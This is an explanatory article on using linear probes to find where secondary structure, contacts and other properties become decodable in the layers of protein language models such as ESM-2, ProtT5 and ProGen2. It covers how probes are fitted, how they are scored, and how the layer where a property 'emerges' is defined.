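# Probing protein language models for biological structure: what linear probes find in each layer, and what they cannot show

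## What is inside a protein language model, and what are researchers looking for there?

A protein language model is a neural network that learns from protein sequences alone, without three-dimensional structures. It is trained to predict either masked amino acids or the next amino acid in the chain. Biologists can nevertheless use the numbers it computes internally to make useful predictions of a protein's shape, stability and location in the cell. Researchers have therefore examined these networks one layer at a time, usually with a linear probe. This is a linear or logistic regression that uses one layer's numbers to predict a known property, such as whether a given amino acid is in a helix.

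### Chains, folds and labels

Cells build proteins by joining amino acids into chains, and each amino acid in a chain is called a residue. There are 20 common amino acids, each with a one-letter code, so a protein can be written as a string of letters. *Protein Language Models Diverge from Natural Language* (Hart, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the average protein length as about 300 residues. Most chains fold into a compact shape, which largely determines what the protein does.

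GB1 is a convenient example because it has only 56 residues and biochemists have studied it heavily. It is one part of protein G, an antibody-binding molecule on the surface of certain *Streptococcus* bacteria. The first line below gives GB1's sequence. The second gives the local shape of the chain at each residue (E for strand, H for helix, C for coil). The ends of each segment can differ by a residue or so between experimental structures.

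```
MTYKLILNGKTLKGETTTEAVDAATAEKVFKQYANDNGVDGEWTYDDATKTFTVTE
EEEEEEEECCCCEEEEEEEECCHHHHHHHHHHHHHHCCCCCEEEEECCCCEEEEEC
```

Biologists call this local shape secondary structure. In a helix, the chain winds into a spiral, and hydrogen bonds tie each residue to the one four places further along. In a strand, the chain is stretched out, and its hydrogen bonds run sideways to another strand, which may be far away in the sequence. Everything else is called coil. GB1 has two strands, then a helix, then two more strands. The four strands lie side by side in a sheet, and the helix packs across one face of it.

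The labels usually come from DSSP, a program that Wolfgang Kabsch and Christian Sander published in 1983. It uses the hydrogen bonds and geometry of a solved structure to assign each residue to one of eight classes: three types of helix, extended strand, isolated bridge, turn, bend, and a remainder. Many studies merge these into helix, strand and coil, but *BERTology Meets Biology* (Vig, Madani and colleagues, 2020) used helix, strand and turn-or-bend. "Three-class" scores from different papers therefore may not measure quite the same thing.

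Some stretches of protein have no single stable structure under the conditions of study, and biologists call them intrinsically disordered. Disorder is different from coil, though the two are easy to confuse. A disordered residue moves among many positions, while a coil residue in GB1 has a roughly fixed place in the fold but isn't part of a helix or strand. Nearly all of GB1 is ordered.

A contact is a property of two residues. Vig and colleagues count a pair as a contact if the two lie within 8 ångströms of each other in the folded protein (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre) and at least six positions apart in the sequence. In GB1, residue 6 on the first strand and residue 53 on the last are in contact. They are 47 positions apart in the sequence but neighbours in the sheet. GB1 has 1,275 pairs of residues at least six positions apart, and only a small minority of them are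 in contact.

A domain is a stretch of chain that evolution has conserved and that folds and works as a unit. GB1, for example, is a domain of the longer protein G. A family is a group of proteins with common ancestry. In the SCOP database, members of a family share at least 30% of their sequence, or less if their structure and function are very similar (Villegas García, 2025, *Protein Language Models*). SCOP then groups families into superfamilies, folds and classes, by increasingly loose resemblance.

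The practical reason for training on sequences is that they are far more plentiful than structures. According to Villegas García, in August 2025 the UniProt database held more than 253 million protein sequences and the Protein Data Bank held about 241,000 experimental structures, a ratio of roughly a thousand to one. The scarcity of structures also means that every probe for secondary structure or contacts takes its labels either from the small, unrepresentative share of proteins whose structures researchers have solved, or from structures that another program has predicted.

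### Training on gaps

Most protein language models treat each residue as one token, the unit in which a language model reads its input. Hart and colleagues note that the vocabulary has slightly over 20 tokens, far fewer than a text model's. The tokens beyond the 20 standard amino acids represent unknown residues, masks and the like.

In masked prediction the trainer replaces a random selection of residues, commonly 15%, with a mask symbol. For GB1 that would be about eight gaps. The network outputs a probability for every amino acid at each gap, and training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

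$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \log p_\theta\left(x_i \mid x_{\setminus M}\right)$$

where $M$ is the set of masked positions, $x_i$ is the true amino acid at position $i$, and $x_{\setminus M}$ is the sequence with the masked positions hidden. A network that gave each of the 20 amino acids the same probability would have a loss of $\ln 20$, about 3.0. One that always gave the true amino acid a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

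Next-token prediction works from left to right. The network predicts each residue from those before it, and for a chain of $n$ residues the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta\left(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}\right)$$

Predicting the next residue is hard, and large models remain mediocre at it. *ProGen2* (Nijkamp, Ruffolo and colleagues, 2022) reports perplexity, the exponential of the prediction loss. A perplexity of 14 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 14 equally likely amino acids. On test proteins with at most 50% sequence identity to the training data, the smallest model had a perplexity of 15.0, and the largest, with about forty times as many parameters, had 13.9. On test proteins that could be closer to the training data, the perplexities were 12.9 and 9.9. So whatever structural information these networks hold,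 they acquired it while making fairly small gains in next-residue prediction.

### From sequence to hidden state

All the models considered here are transformers, as are most text models. A transformer turns each token into a vector of numbers, marks the token's position in the chain, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for residue $i$ after layer $l$ is called the hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$. Nearly all probing work uses these hidden states.

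Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between positions. From the current vectors it computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ for every residue, and then a set of weights

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

with $d$ the length of the query vector. Residue $i$ receives the weighted sum $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. If $\alpha_{6,53}$ is large in GB1, much of what residue 6 receives comes from residue 53. A layer runs several such computations side by side, called heads, each with its own learned weights. The feed-forward part is a small network that processes each residue's vector separately, with no exchange between positions.

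Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, a standard layer computes

$$\tilde h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + \text{attn}_i\left(h_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_n^{(l-1)}\right), \qquad h_i^{(l)} = \tilde h_i^{(l)} + \text{ff}\left(\tilde h_i^{(l)}\right)$$

ProGen2 differs slightly in that both parts use the same input and the layer adds their results at once. Interpretability researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, information from layer 3 can still be present at layer 30, but a later layer can cancel that information or obscure it by adding larger terms. After the last layer, a small output head converts the hidden state into probabilities for the amino acids.

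In the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2, each of the 33 layers produces a hidden state of 1,280 numbers for each letter in a protein's sequence. GB1's 56 letters therefore produce about 2.4 million numbers, none of them labeled, which is why nobody reads hidden states by eye.

The training objective also determines which residues can influence a hidden state. In a masked model, every hidden state can depend on the whole chain. In a next-token model, $h_{53}$ can depend on residue 6, but $h_6$ depends only on residues 1 to 6, so it cannot contain anything about residue 53 beyond what those six residues imply. Nijkamp and colleagues trained on every sequence both forwards and backwards, but in any one run each hidden state still depends on residues from only one side. A difference in probe scores between a masked model and a next-token model may come from this restriction alone.

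### The main model families

Four families account for most of the work on layers.

| Family | Parameters (layers) | Training objective | Context for each residue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 8M (6), 35M (12), 150M (30), 650M (33), 3B (36), 15B (48) | masked prediction | whole chain |
| ESM C | 300M (30), 600M (36), 6B (80) | masked prediction | whole chain |
| ProtT5 | 3B (24) | masked prediction | whole chain |
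| ProGen2 | 151M (12), 764M (27), 2.7B (32), 6.4B (32) | next-token prediction | earlier residues only |

Researchers at Meta developed ESM-2, and its model card on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists the sizes and depths. They trained it on UniRef, a version of UniProt that groups near-duplicate sequences so that heavily sequenced proteins do not dominate the training data. *ESM Cambrian*, EvolutionaryScale's own page on the successor, ESM C, reports that the 300M version matches the 650M ESM-2 at contact prediction. All three sizes have open weights, which outsiders need in order to probe them. The non-profit Biohub (2026) now distributes the ESM C models and gives their training set as about 2.8 billion sequences.

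Elnaggar, Heinzinger and colleagues trained ProtT5 and several other architectures for *ProtTrans* (2020). ProtT5 has an encoder that reads the sequence and a decoder that reconstructs it; researchers normally take hidden states from the encoder. ProGen2 is intended mainly for generating new proteins and scoring mutations, which suits its left-to-right prediction.

Claims about where a property is found in protein language models rest mostly on small and medium-sized models. *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* (Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the broadest layer-by-layer comparisons to date, covering 13 models, but hardware limits kept it to models of at most 3 billion parameters. For properties of single residues, the study also left out the 3B ESM-2 and the 2.7B ProGen2, and the hidden states of the remaining models still filled 9.8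 terabytes.

### Why filling gaps could reward structure

Neither loss function contains a term for structure, but evolution gives a reason to expect structural information in the hidden states. A mutation that destroys a protein's fold usually destroys its function, and organisms that carry it tend to leave fewer descendants. The sequences in today's databases have passed through this selection, so they contain patterns that reflect the constraints of folding.

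Conservation is one mark that structure leaves on protein sequences. Residues 26, 30 and 34 of GB1 sit four apart on the helix, a little more than one turn, so they all face the sheet and stay out of the water. Related proteins tend to keep water-avoiding residues at such positions, while the outward-facing ones vary more freely. If the trainer masks residue 30, a phenylalanine, a network whose hidden state at that position encoded "helix, inward side" could rule out most charged amino acids and lower its loss.

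Coevolution also leaves a pattern in protein sequences. If a mutation replaces a small residue with a bulky one, a second mutation in a residue that touches it can restore the fit. Biologists can detect this by aligning many related sequences, one per row, so that corresponding positions share a column. The columns for two touching residues tend to change together. Earlier statistical methods relied on such alignments, and Nijkamp and colleagues describe one, the Potts model, that scores covariation between pairs of positions within a single family. Vig and colleagues suggest that the same dependence could lead a language model to direct attention to the contacts of a masked residue, since they help predict it. The language model, however, gets one sequence at a time and no alignment, so any information it uses about related sequences has to be in its weights.

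Biohub's core hypothesis for its models is an ambitious version of this argument. It holds that training on sequences from across all life will make a network learn the rules by which proteins fold and interact. But a network could also lower its loss without learning these rules, by identifying the protein's family and predicting the amino acid that usually occurs at that position in the family. It would then fill the gap at residue 30 correctly without representing a helix.

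Some evidence suggests that a protein's similarity to the training data matters a good deal. Joeres and colleagues fitted linear probes to each layer of ESM-2 and ProGen2 models to predict the masked or next amino acid, which measures how well the training task can be done from that layer. They compared ordinary protein domains with proteins from environmental samples that share less than 30% of their sequence with anything in UniProt. The loss was similar for both groups in the early layers, but fell much faster for the ordinary domains in the deeper layers. This would be expected if the deep layers relied on memorized families, but the environmental proteins may be harder to predict for other reasons. Joeres and colleagues conclude that their tests of memorization do not support a single explanation.

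The evolutionary argument is also weaker for disorder than for helices or contacts, because a disordered stretch has no fixed fold to conserve. Disordered stretches are more often recognizable by their composition, which tends to be rich in charged and polar residues, and a network could detect that from the sequence without representing a fold.

### Readable and used

Researchers have known for some years that the hidden states contain structural information. Elnaggar and colleagues fed the last hidden states of ProtT5 into a small supervised network and predicted secondary structure better than the best methods of the time, which relied on alignments. Their result did not show at which layer the information becomes available, or whether ProtT5 uses it.

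Linear probes can test at which layer a property becomes available. A property is linearly decodable at a layer if a linear probe fitted on some proteins can predict it from that layer's hidden states on other proteins. For GB1, one would apply probes to $h_{30}^{(1)}$, $h_{30}^{(2)}$ and so on, and note the layer at which they begin to predict "helix" reliably. In papers, a property that "emerges" at some layer is usually one that becomes linearly decodable at that depth in a trained network, though the word can also refer to a stage of training or a model size. An image classifier is trained to make its categories linearly separable at the last layer. A protein language model is trained to predict amino acids, so its training does not determine in advance where secondary structure will be easiest to decode. That could be in the middle layers, at the end, or equally across many layers.

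A probe can find a property in a hidden state even if the model doesn't use it. The state can encode that residue 30 lies in a helix merely because that fact follows from other things the network has computed, and the later layers may not use it. Vig and colleagues write that hidden states show what a model knows "but not necessarily how it operationalizes that knowledge". To test whether the model uses the helix information, researchers have to change it in $h_{30}$, leave the rest of the vector as intact as possible, and run the remaining layers. If the probabilities for the masked residue don't change, the prediction did not depend on that information at that layer, however high the probe scored.

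## How is a linear probe fitted and compared across layers?

To find the layer of ESM-2 at which GB1's helix becomes readable, a researcher fits a separate probe to each layer and compares the scores. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Freeze the language model, so that fitting the probes cannot change its weights.
2. Run each protein through the model and save the hidden states of every layer.
3. Attach a label to each hidden state, such as DSSP's "helix" for residue 30 of GB1.
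4. Divide the proteins into training, validation and test groups, keeping similar sequences in the same group.
5. For each layer, fit a regression to the training proteins, and use the validation proteins to decide how strongly to regularize it.
6. Score each probe on the test proteins.
7. Plot the score against the layer number.

The model is frozen while the probe is fitted, so a good score can come only from the saved hidden states and the regression. If fitting the probe also changed the model's weights, the score would measure what the model can learn from the labels.

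### Saving the hidden states and splitting the proteins

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) named the method and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through an image classifier, but could read saved features for about 6,000 images a second from disk. Probing studies therefore usually run each protein through the model once and fit all the probes to the stored vectors.

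The labels have to line up with those vectors. ESM-2 adds a marker token at each end of a sequence, so GB1's 56 residues produce 58 vectors per layer, and the researcher has to discard the first and last. Otherwise, every label shifts by one place. This mistake is easy to miss because neighboring residues usually share a label. In GB1, 46 of the 55 labels that still fall on a residue would be correct.

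Splitting residues at random would be a worse mistake, because residue 30 of GB1 might land in the training group and residue 31 in the test group. A probe could then score well by recognizing GB1. Joeres and colleagues took secondary-structure data from SCOPe40, a collection of protein domains clustered at 40% sequence similarity, which removes close relatives. Distant relatives can still end up in both groups and inflate the score.

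The split also determines what a score means. *Match and Correct* (2026) examines the Evoformer, a component of structure-prediction networks, and compares a probe shared by all proteins with probes fitted to one protein at a time. The shared probe is tested on new proteins, whereas a single-protein probe is tested only on new pairs of residues from the protein it was fitted to. A single-protein probe's score is therefore no evidence that structure is encoded the same way across proteins.

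### Fitting the regression

For a label with several classes, such as helix, strand and coil, the probe is a logistic regression. It gives each class $c$ a weight vector $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$, and turns the hidden state of residue $i$ at layer $l$ into probabilities:

$$p\left(y_i = c \mid h_i^{(l)}\right) = \frac{\exp\left(w_c \cdot h_i^{(l)} + b_c\right)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\left(w_{c'} \cdot h_i^{(l)} + b_{c'}\right)}$$

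Fitting means choosing the weights $W$ and constants $b$ that minimize

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p\left(y_i \mid h_i^{(l)}\right) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

over the $N$ training residues. For the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, a three-class probe has 3 × 1,281 = 3,843 adjustable numbers. Alain and Bengio point out that the problem is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. A difference between two layers therefore shouldn't come from one probe having had an unlucky start.

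The term with $\lambda$ is the regularization, which penalizes large weights. Without it, a probe with many features and few examples can fit any set of training labels. For example, given 1,000 proteins with 1,280 features each, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training set perfectly, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. A classifier trained on those random labels would do no better than guessing on new proteins.

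Hidden states can differ in scale from layer to layer, so the same $\lambda$ can restrict some probes more than others. To correct for this, researchers commonly standardize each feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, using only the training proteins, and choose $\lambda$ separately for each layer.

If the label is a number, such as a melting temperature, the probe is a linear regression. It predicts $\hat y = w \cdot h + b$ and minimizes the squared error, usually with the same penalty.

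The best layer may depend on the type of probe. Joeres and colleagues also used a nearest-neighbor probe, which predicts a label from the ten most similar hidden states. Its curves looked much like those of the linear probes, but the best layers of the two methods differed by a median of two layers. A claim that a property peaks at layer 24 rather than layer 25 is therefore more precise than the method can support.

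### Whole proteins and pairs of residues

Some labels, such as location in the cell, belong to a whole protein. The usual solution is mean pooling, which averages the hidden states over all $n$ residues:

$$\bar h^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{(l)}$$

For GB1 this replaces 56 vectors with one. A linear probe on the average has a simple interpretation, since

$$w \cdot \bar h^{(l)} + b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w \cdot h_i^{(l)} + b\right)$$

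The probe scores each residue and averages the scores. This works well for properties that many residues share. If a property depends on a single site in a 300-residue protein, the information about it gets only 1/300 of the weight in the average, unless attention has spread that information to other positions.

Contacts need features for two residues. Vig and colleagues joined the elementwise difference and the elementwise product of the two hidden states:

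$$\phi_{ij}^{(l)} = \left[\, h_i^{(l)} - h_j^{(l)} \;;\; h_i^{(l)} \odot h_j^{(l)} \,\right]$$

The product is essential because a probe that received only $h_i$ and $h_j$ side by side would score each pair as $u \cdot h_i + v \cdot h_j$, a number for one residue plus a number for the other. Suppose residue $a$ touches $b$, and $c$ touches $d$. The scores of these two true contacts would have the same total as those of the false pairs $(a, d)$ and $(c, b)$, so the probe could not rank both true contacts above both false ones. With the product, the probe can give higher scores to pairs whose hidden states match. It is still linear in $\phi_{ij}$, but not in the hidden states.

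Residues close together in the sequence are usually close in space, so probing for spatial distance also has to account for sequence separation. *Match and Correct* predicts the distance between two residues by linear regression, and one version fits separate probes for six ranges of sequence separation, from immediate neighbors to pairs at least 50 positions apart.

### Why the image classifier improved with depth

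Alain and Bengio trained probes on ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, to predict those same categories. On validation images, the probes' error was 0.99 on the raw pixels, 0.94 after the first block and 0.31 after the last, and it fell at nearly every step in between.

This may seem to conflict with a basic result of information theory, the data processing inequality. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $Z$ cannot hold more information about $X$ than $Y$ does:

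$$X \to Y \to Z \quad\Rightarrow\quad I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

Each layer receives only the output of the one before it, so the network cannot gain information about the photograph, but it can make the information it has easier to use. Training directly rewards linear separability only at the last layer, and Alain and Bengio explain the gradual improvement in earlier layers as a by-product.

The inequality applies to all the hidden states of a layer taken together, but a probe for secondary structure reads the hidden state of one residue at a time. Attention can bring information about residue 26 into the hidden state of residue 30. A rising curve can therefore mean that information has arrived from elsewhere in the chain, that it has become easier to read linearly, or both. If the curve falls, the information may still be present in the layer.

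If the explanation is right, a protein language model should improve steadily from layer to layer only at the task it was trained on. Joeres and colleagues tested this by training ESM-2 150M further on six whole-protein tasks, one at a time, and probing it again. The original model's probe scores rose and then fell across the layers. After the extra training, scores for the new task generally rose through to the last layer, while the model's layers became worse at predicting masked amino acids. This is good evidence that the training objective affects how scores change across layers, although it comes from a single model.

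### Scoring the predictions

Suppose the test proteins have 1,000 residues, of which 400 are helical. The probe labels 380 residues helical, and 320 of those labels are right. That gives 320 true positives ($TP$), 60 false positives ($FP$), 80 false negatives ($FN$) and 540 true negatives ($TN$).

Accuracy is the share of correct labels: $(320 + 540)/1{,}000 = 0.86$. F1 combines precision, the share of "helix" labels that are right (320/380 = 0.84), with recall, the share of helical residues that the probe finds (320/400 = 0.80):

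$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{640}{780} = 0.82$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts and runs from −1 to 1:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}} = \frac{168{,}000}{237{,}790} = 0.71$$

The scores differ mainly because a useless probe would score differently on each metric. The table compares this probe with two useless ones and with a probe that makes errors at the same rates on a rarer label. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall on helical residues and recall on all other residues.

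| Predictions on 1,000 residues | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probe, 400 residues positive | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Always "not helix" | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "helix" | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Same error rates, 40 residues positive | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

(The MCC of a constant prediction is strictly undefined, and by convention it counts as 0.)

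Accuracy is a fair measure when the classes are similar in size. When a label is rare, a probe can score high accuracy by never predicting it. Jiang (2026) found in *Refit the Probe* that accuracy and balanced accuracy differed by up to 0.55 on one very uneven set of labels. F1 is suitable when one class is of interest and correct rejections matter little, but it depends on which class counts as positive. In the example, F1 is 0.89 when "not helix" is the positive class. MCC treats the two classes alike and gives no credit for always predicting the same class. Joeres and colleagues used it for all their classification tasks.

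The last row shows why researchers shouldn't compare raw scores between properties. Its probe finds the same share of positives and rejects the same share of negatives as the probe in the first row, but its MCC is 0.41 rather than 0.71 because the label is rarer. This problem doesn't arise when comparing two layers on the same residues with the same labels.

Rare labels often need a score based on ranking. Vig and colleagues scored contacts by precision at $L/5$, the share of true contacts among the $L/5$ pairs that the probe ranks highest, where $L$ is the length of the protein. For GB1, these are the top 11 of 1,275 pairs, so the score does not cover contacts further down the list. For binding sites, which made up 4.8% of residues, they used precision at $L/20$.

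The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) evaluates the whole ranking, and its value for a random ranking is about equal to the fraction of positives. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses AUPRC to evaluate probes for the residues that line binding pockets, which make up about one in fifteen residues. The paper probes Boltz-1, which predicts structures and is not a language model, but its methods for comparing layers also apply to language models.

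For numerical labels, Joeres and colleagues reported the Pearson correlation. It measures how closely predictions rise and fall with the true values, so it would be perfect even if every predicted melting temperature were 20 degrees too high.

Each score also needs an error bar. Individual residues can't be treated as independent samples when calculating it, because residues in the same protein resemble each other, as do proteins in the same family. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues therefore resampled whole families, which made their intervals about twice as wide as resampling single proteins did.

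### Onset, peak and gain

Write $S_l$ for the score at layer $l$. The peak is the layer with the highest score. The onset is the first layer whose score reaches a stated fraction $m$ of the best one, and the gain is the improvement over the layer before:

$$l_{\text{peak}} = \arg\max_l S_l, \qquad l_{\text{onset}} = \min\left\{l : S_l \ge m \max_k S_k\right\}, \qquad g_l = S_l - S_{l-1}$$

Take an invented six-layer model with these scores:

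| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Gain | – | +0.20 | +0.06 | +0.03 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

The peak is layer 5. With $m = 0.95$ the threshold is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, so the onset is layer 3. Other definitions in use give other answers. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), on text models, takes the first layer with an accuracy of at least 0.6. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) plots the gain per layer. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues used two measures: the first layer that reliably beats probes fitted to shuffled labels, and the first to achieve 90% of the total improvement over the starting layer. If shuffled labels would score 0.45, the invented curve gives:

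| Rule for "where it emerges" | Threshold | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| First score above shuffled labels | 0.45 | 1 |
| First score of at least 0.60 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Largest gain | – | 2 |
| First score within 95% of the best | 0.76 | 3 |
| 90% of the improvement over layer 1 | 0.77 | 4 |
| Best score | – | 5 |

One curve thus supports placing the property's emergence at any of the first five layers. The same happens with real data. In Boltz-1, probes could decode binding pockets above the shuffled-label threshold from the first of 48 blocks, but 90% of the improvement had accumulated only by layers 14 to 27, depending on the kind of protein and on which of the network's internal features the probe read. It would be accurate to report that binding pockets emerge either in the first block or near the middle.

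Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, found a similar disagreement in the text model BERT. A network can spread information over several layers, or discard it later, and a probe on one layer would then miss it. They therefore gave each probe a learned weighted sum of all layers up to $l$, and defined the gain $\Delta^{(l)}$ as the improvement from adding layer $l$. An average of the layer numbers, weighted by these gains, summarizes the curve:

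$$\bar E_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,\Delta^{(l)}}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} \Delta^{(l)}}$$

In the 24-layer BERT, the gains for many tasks were highest in layers 1 to 7, but a probe that could use all the layers at once put most of its weight on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy cases that a probe can predict from shallow statistics, while harder cases need the later layers.

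A low threshold is especially likely to pick up shallow cues. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), the probe at the onset layer failed to beat a simple baseline built from the words of the prompt in 12 of 24 cases. If the threshold is a percentage of the best score, a property that is already easy to predict at layer 1 has its onset there, even when later layers predict it noticeably better. Measuring the improvement over the first layer avoids this problem, but a noisy maximum can then shift the onset layer.

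Shuffled labels give a less arbitrary threshold, but the chance of a false positive grows with the number of layers tested. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues shuffled the labels within each protein and refitted the probes 100 times at every layer. They set each layer's threshold at the 96th-lowest of the 100 scores, so a probe with no real signal has less than a 5% chance of exceeding it at that layer. Across all 48 layers, however, about seven in ten of the shuffled curves crossed the threshold at least once.

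Requiring several consecutive layers above the threshold only partly prevents false onsets. Each layer adds to the residual stream of the one before, so neighboring scores share much of their noise, and accidental high scores come in runs. In simulated data with a weak signal starting at stage 20, a rule of three consecutive layers put the onset at stage 1, while a five-layer rule correctly put it at stage 20. On Boltz-1, the three-layer rule found a false onset in 12 to 17% of the shuffled curves, and the five-layer rule in 4 to 7%. The five-layer rule doesn't suit every model, however, because in the six-layer ESM-2 it could return only layer 1 or layer 2.

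### Choosing and comparing layers

When a score reaches its maximum at several layers, which layer scores best can be due to chance. Jiang trained small networks to track how deeply brackets are nested, and every architecture reached a perfect score at two to four consecutive layers. In one architecture, the best layer switched between two neighbors from one training run to the next. Jiang therefore takes the shallowest layer within half a percentage point of the maximum.

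The highest of many noisy scores also tends to be too high. Suppose all 33 layers of ESM-2 650M had a true score of 0.80, each measured with an independent error of about 0.01. The best measured score would average about 0.82. Real neighboring layers have correlated errors, so the bias would be smaller, but not zero. Choosing the layer on the validation proteins and reporting its score on test proteins not used to choose it avoids this bias. Joeres and colleagues report best-layer scores on their validation splits, so those scores are probably slightly too high.

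Choosing a layer can take little compute. Joeres and colleagues found that, for ESM-2 models, 15% of a dataset was enough to find a layer with at least 95% of the best score. Their software, PLMSommelier, probes such a sample, picks the shallowest layer within 2% of the best, and removes the layers above it to make the model smaller and faster. On the invented curve, this rule would choose layer 4, although the peak is at layer 5.

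Researchers often use the last layer without comparing it with the others. Joeres and colleagues found that the last layer gave the best linear probe in only about 21% of 186 combinations of model and task. Ranking models by their last layers can therefore favor models that perform best near their last layer, so it is fairer to compare each model at its best layer.

Layer numbers are also hard to compare between models of different depth. Layer 12 is the end of ESM-2 35M, a third of the way through ESM C 600M, and less than a sixth of the way through ESM C 6B. Researchers therefore often plot scores against relative depth, the layer number divided by the total. Tenney and colleagues found some support for this in text models, where tasks occupied roughly the same relative positions in 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT. But if a property takes a fixed number of attention steps to compute,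 it would appear at the same absolute layer in a shallow model and a deep one, and so at a smaller relative depth in the deep one. Reporting both the layer number and the relative depth is safest. In a six-layer model, one layer is a sixth of the depth, so small differences in relative onset mean little.

Studies number layers differently. Tenney and colleagues use layer 0 for the token vectors before any attention, whereas Rahimimovassagh and colleagues use it for the output of the first block. A property "decodable at layer 0" could therefore come from single tokens in one study and from a full block of computation in another.

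A similar problem can occur at the last layer. Many transformers apply a final normalization, which rescales each hidden state just before the output head. Jiang notes that for the GPT-NeoX text models, the usual software option for returning hidden states gives the raw residual stream for every layer except the last, whose output has already been normalized. A sudden change in the probe score at the last layer could then come from the rescaling rather than from the last block's computation. A researcher can check a protein model for this by attaching a hook to the last block. The hook is a small function that copies the block's output as the model runs, and the researcher can compare this copy with the last vector the library returns.

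## At which layers can secondary structure be read?

In models trained by masked prediction, linear probes can predict secondary structure from the early layers, and their scores keep rising until the last layer or shortly before it. This is why some studies describe secondary structure as an early property while others find that deep layers predict it best.

### The first evidence

In *Biological structure and function emerge from scaling unsupervised learning*, Rives, Meier and colleagues (2021; first preprint 2019) trained transformers of up to 36 layers on as many as 250 million protein sequences. They reported that linear projections (linear probes) could identify secondary structure in the hidden states.

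Rives and colleagues argued that researchers should compare a trained network with an untrained one, because networks with random weights can also produce useful features. Random weights still give each amino acid its own vector, from which a probe can learn, for example, that alanine is common in helices and proline is rare in them. Only what a probe can read beyond that can be attributed to training. In one such comparison, versions of the same gene from different species clustered together in the model's representations only after training.

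*Supplementary Information for Biological structure and function emerge from scaling unsupervised learning* describes a test of secondary structure on 15,297 protein domains with DSSP labels. The test held out whole families, superfamilies or, in the strictest version, folds, so that no test protein had the same fold as any protein used to fit the probe. Rives and colleagues found that the structural information generalized across folds, so the probe can't have succeeded merely by recognizing a fold from its own training data. But the language model could have seen sequences with the test folds, because the hold-out applied only to the probe.

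Elnaggar and colleagues tested only the last layer. They reported three-class accuracies of 81% to 87% using a small convolutional network that read the hidden states of 13 neighboring residues at once. They also tried logistic regression on ProtBert-BFD, one of their masked models. It classified 79.3% of residues correctly in a set of 364 recent proteins with little similarity to the training proteins, and 74.3% in a smaller, older set. The convolutional network scored 81.1% and 76.1%, only about two percentage points higher than this linear probe, which read a single hidden state.

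Vig and colleagues examined each layer separately, mainly in TapeBert, a masked model with 12 layers and 94 million parameters that was trained on 31 million sequences from the Pfam database of protein families. They fitted linear probes on 8,678 labeled proteins and measured F1 on 2,170 others. Information about secondary structure built up in the lower layers, before the model fully encoded binding sites and contacts. The share of attention that went to helices, strands and turns, however, was fairly even across the layers.

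### Scores in current models

Joeres and colleagues compared many more models with a single method, fitting linear probes to every layer of ten models that produce one hidden state per residue. The table gives the probes' MCC in predicting DSSP labels.

| Model | Layers | Numbers per hidden state | Three classes, best layer | Three classes, last layer | Eight classes, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
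| ESM-2 8M | 6 | 320 | 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.516 |
| ESM-2 35M | 12 | 480 | 0.700 | 0.696 | 0.574 |
| ESM-2 150M | 30 | 640 | 0.746 | 0.743 | 0.631 |
| ESM-2 650M | 33 | 1,280 | 0.780 | 0.776 | 0.673 |
| ESM C 300M | 30 | 960 | 0.780 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| ESM C 600M | 36 | 1,152 | 0.791 | 0.787 | 0.683 |
| ProtT5 | 24 | 1,024 | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| ProstT5 | 24 | 1,024 | 0.821 | 0.821 | 0.733 |
| ProGen2 Small | 12 | 1,024 | 0.513 | 0.471 | 0.416 |
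| ProGen2 Medium | 27 | 1,536 | 0.588 | 0.567 | 0.480 |

In most models the score rose through almost all the layers and dropped slightly at the end. Joeres and colleagues attribute the rise to the similarity between this task and the training task, since both concern single residues. They attribute the drop to training, which requires the last layer's hidden states to distinguish the 20 amino acids.

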